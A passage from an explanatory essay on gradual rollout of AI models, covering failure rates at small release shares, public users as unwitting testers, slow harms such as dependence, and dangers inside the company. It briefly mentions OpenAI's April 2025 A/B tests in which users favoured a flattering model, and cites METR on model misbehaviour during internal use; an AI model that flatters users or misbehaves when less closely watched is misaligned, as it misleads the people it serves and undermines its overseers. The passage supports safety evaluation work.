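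### Releasing to a few people at a time

A company can also give a new model to a random 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone. This deals with the first two filters, because the users are representative and do whatever they normally do. It also produces a very large number of conversations. If 1% of users have a million conversations a day, the failure in the earlier example, which affects 5 in 100,000 conversations overall, will happen about 50 times on the first day.

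Failures during a gradual release affect members of the public, who may not know they are testing anything and may act on a dangerous answer. Gradual release is therefore better for finding annoying faults than deadly ones, unless the company has already ruled out the worst dangers by other means.

Fifty failures are also of little use if nobody recognises them. OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025 were a small random release of this kind, and users liked the flattering model. Google tested AI Overviews on a share of its search traffic before launch and still did not anticipate the searches that embarrassed it. A small release attracts less attention than a big one, so fewer people look for mistakes.

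A fast rollout also limits what a company can detect. A company that goes from 1% of users to everyone in two days can catch a fault that appears in a single answer, but not a dependence on the model that takes a month to develop. It could keep a small group on the new model for several months before the full release, but few companies would want to hold back a finished product that long. An easier option is to leave a random group on the old model after the launch and compare the two groups, which would reveal slow harms sooner than waiting for complaints.

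Early users and gradual release both come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists theft of the model and misuse by employees, as well as the misbehaviour during internal use that embedded evaluators look for.
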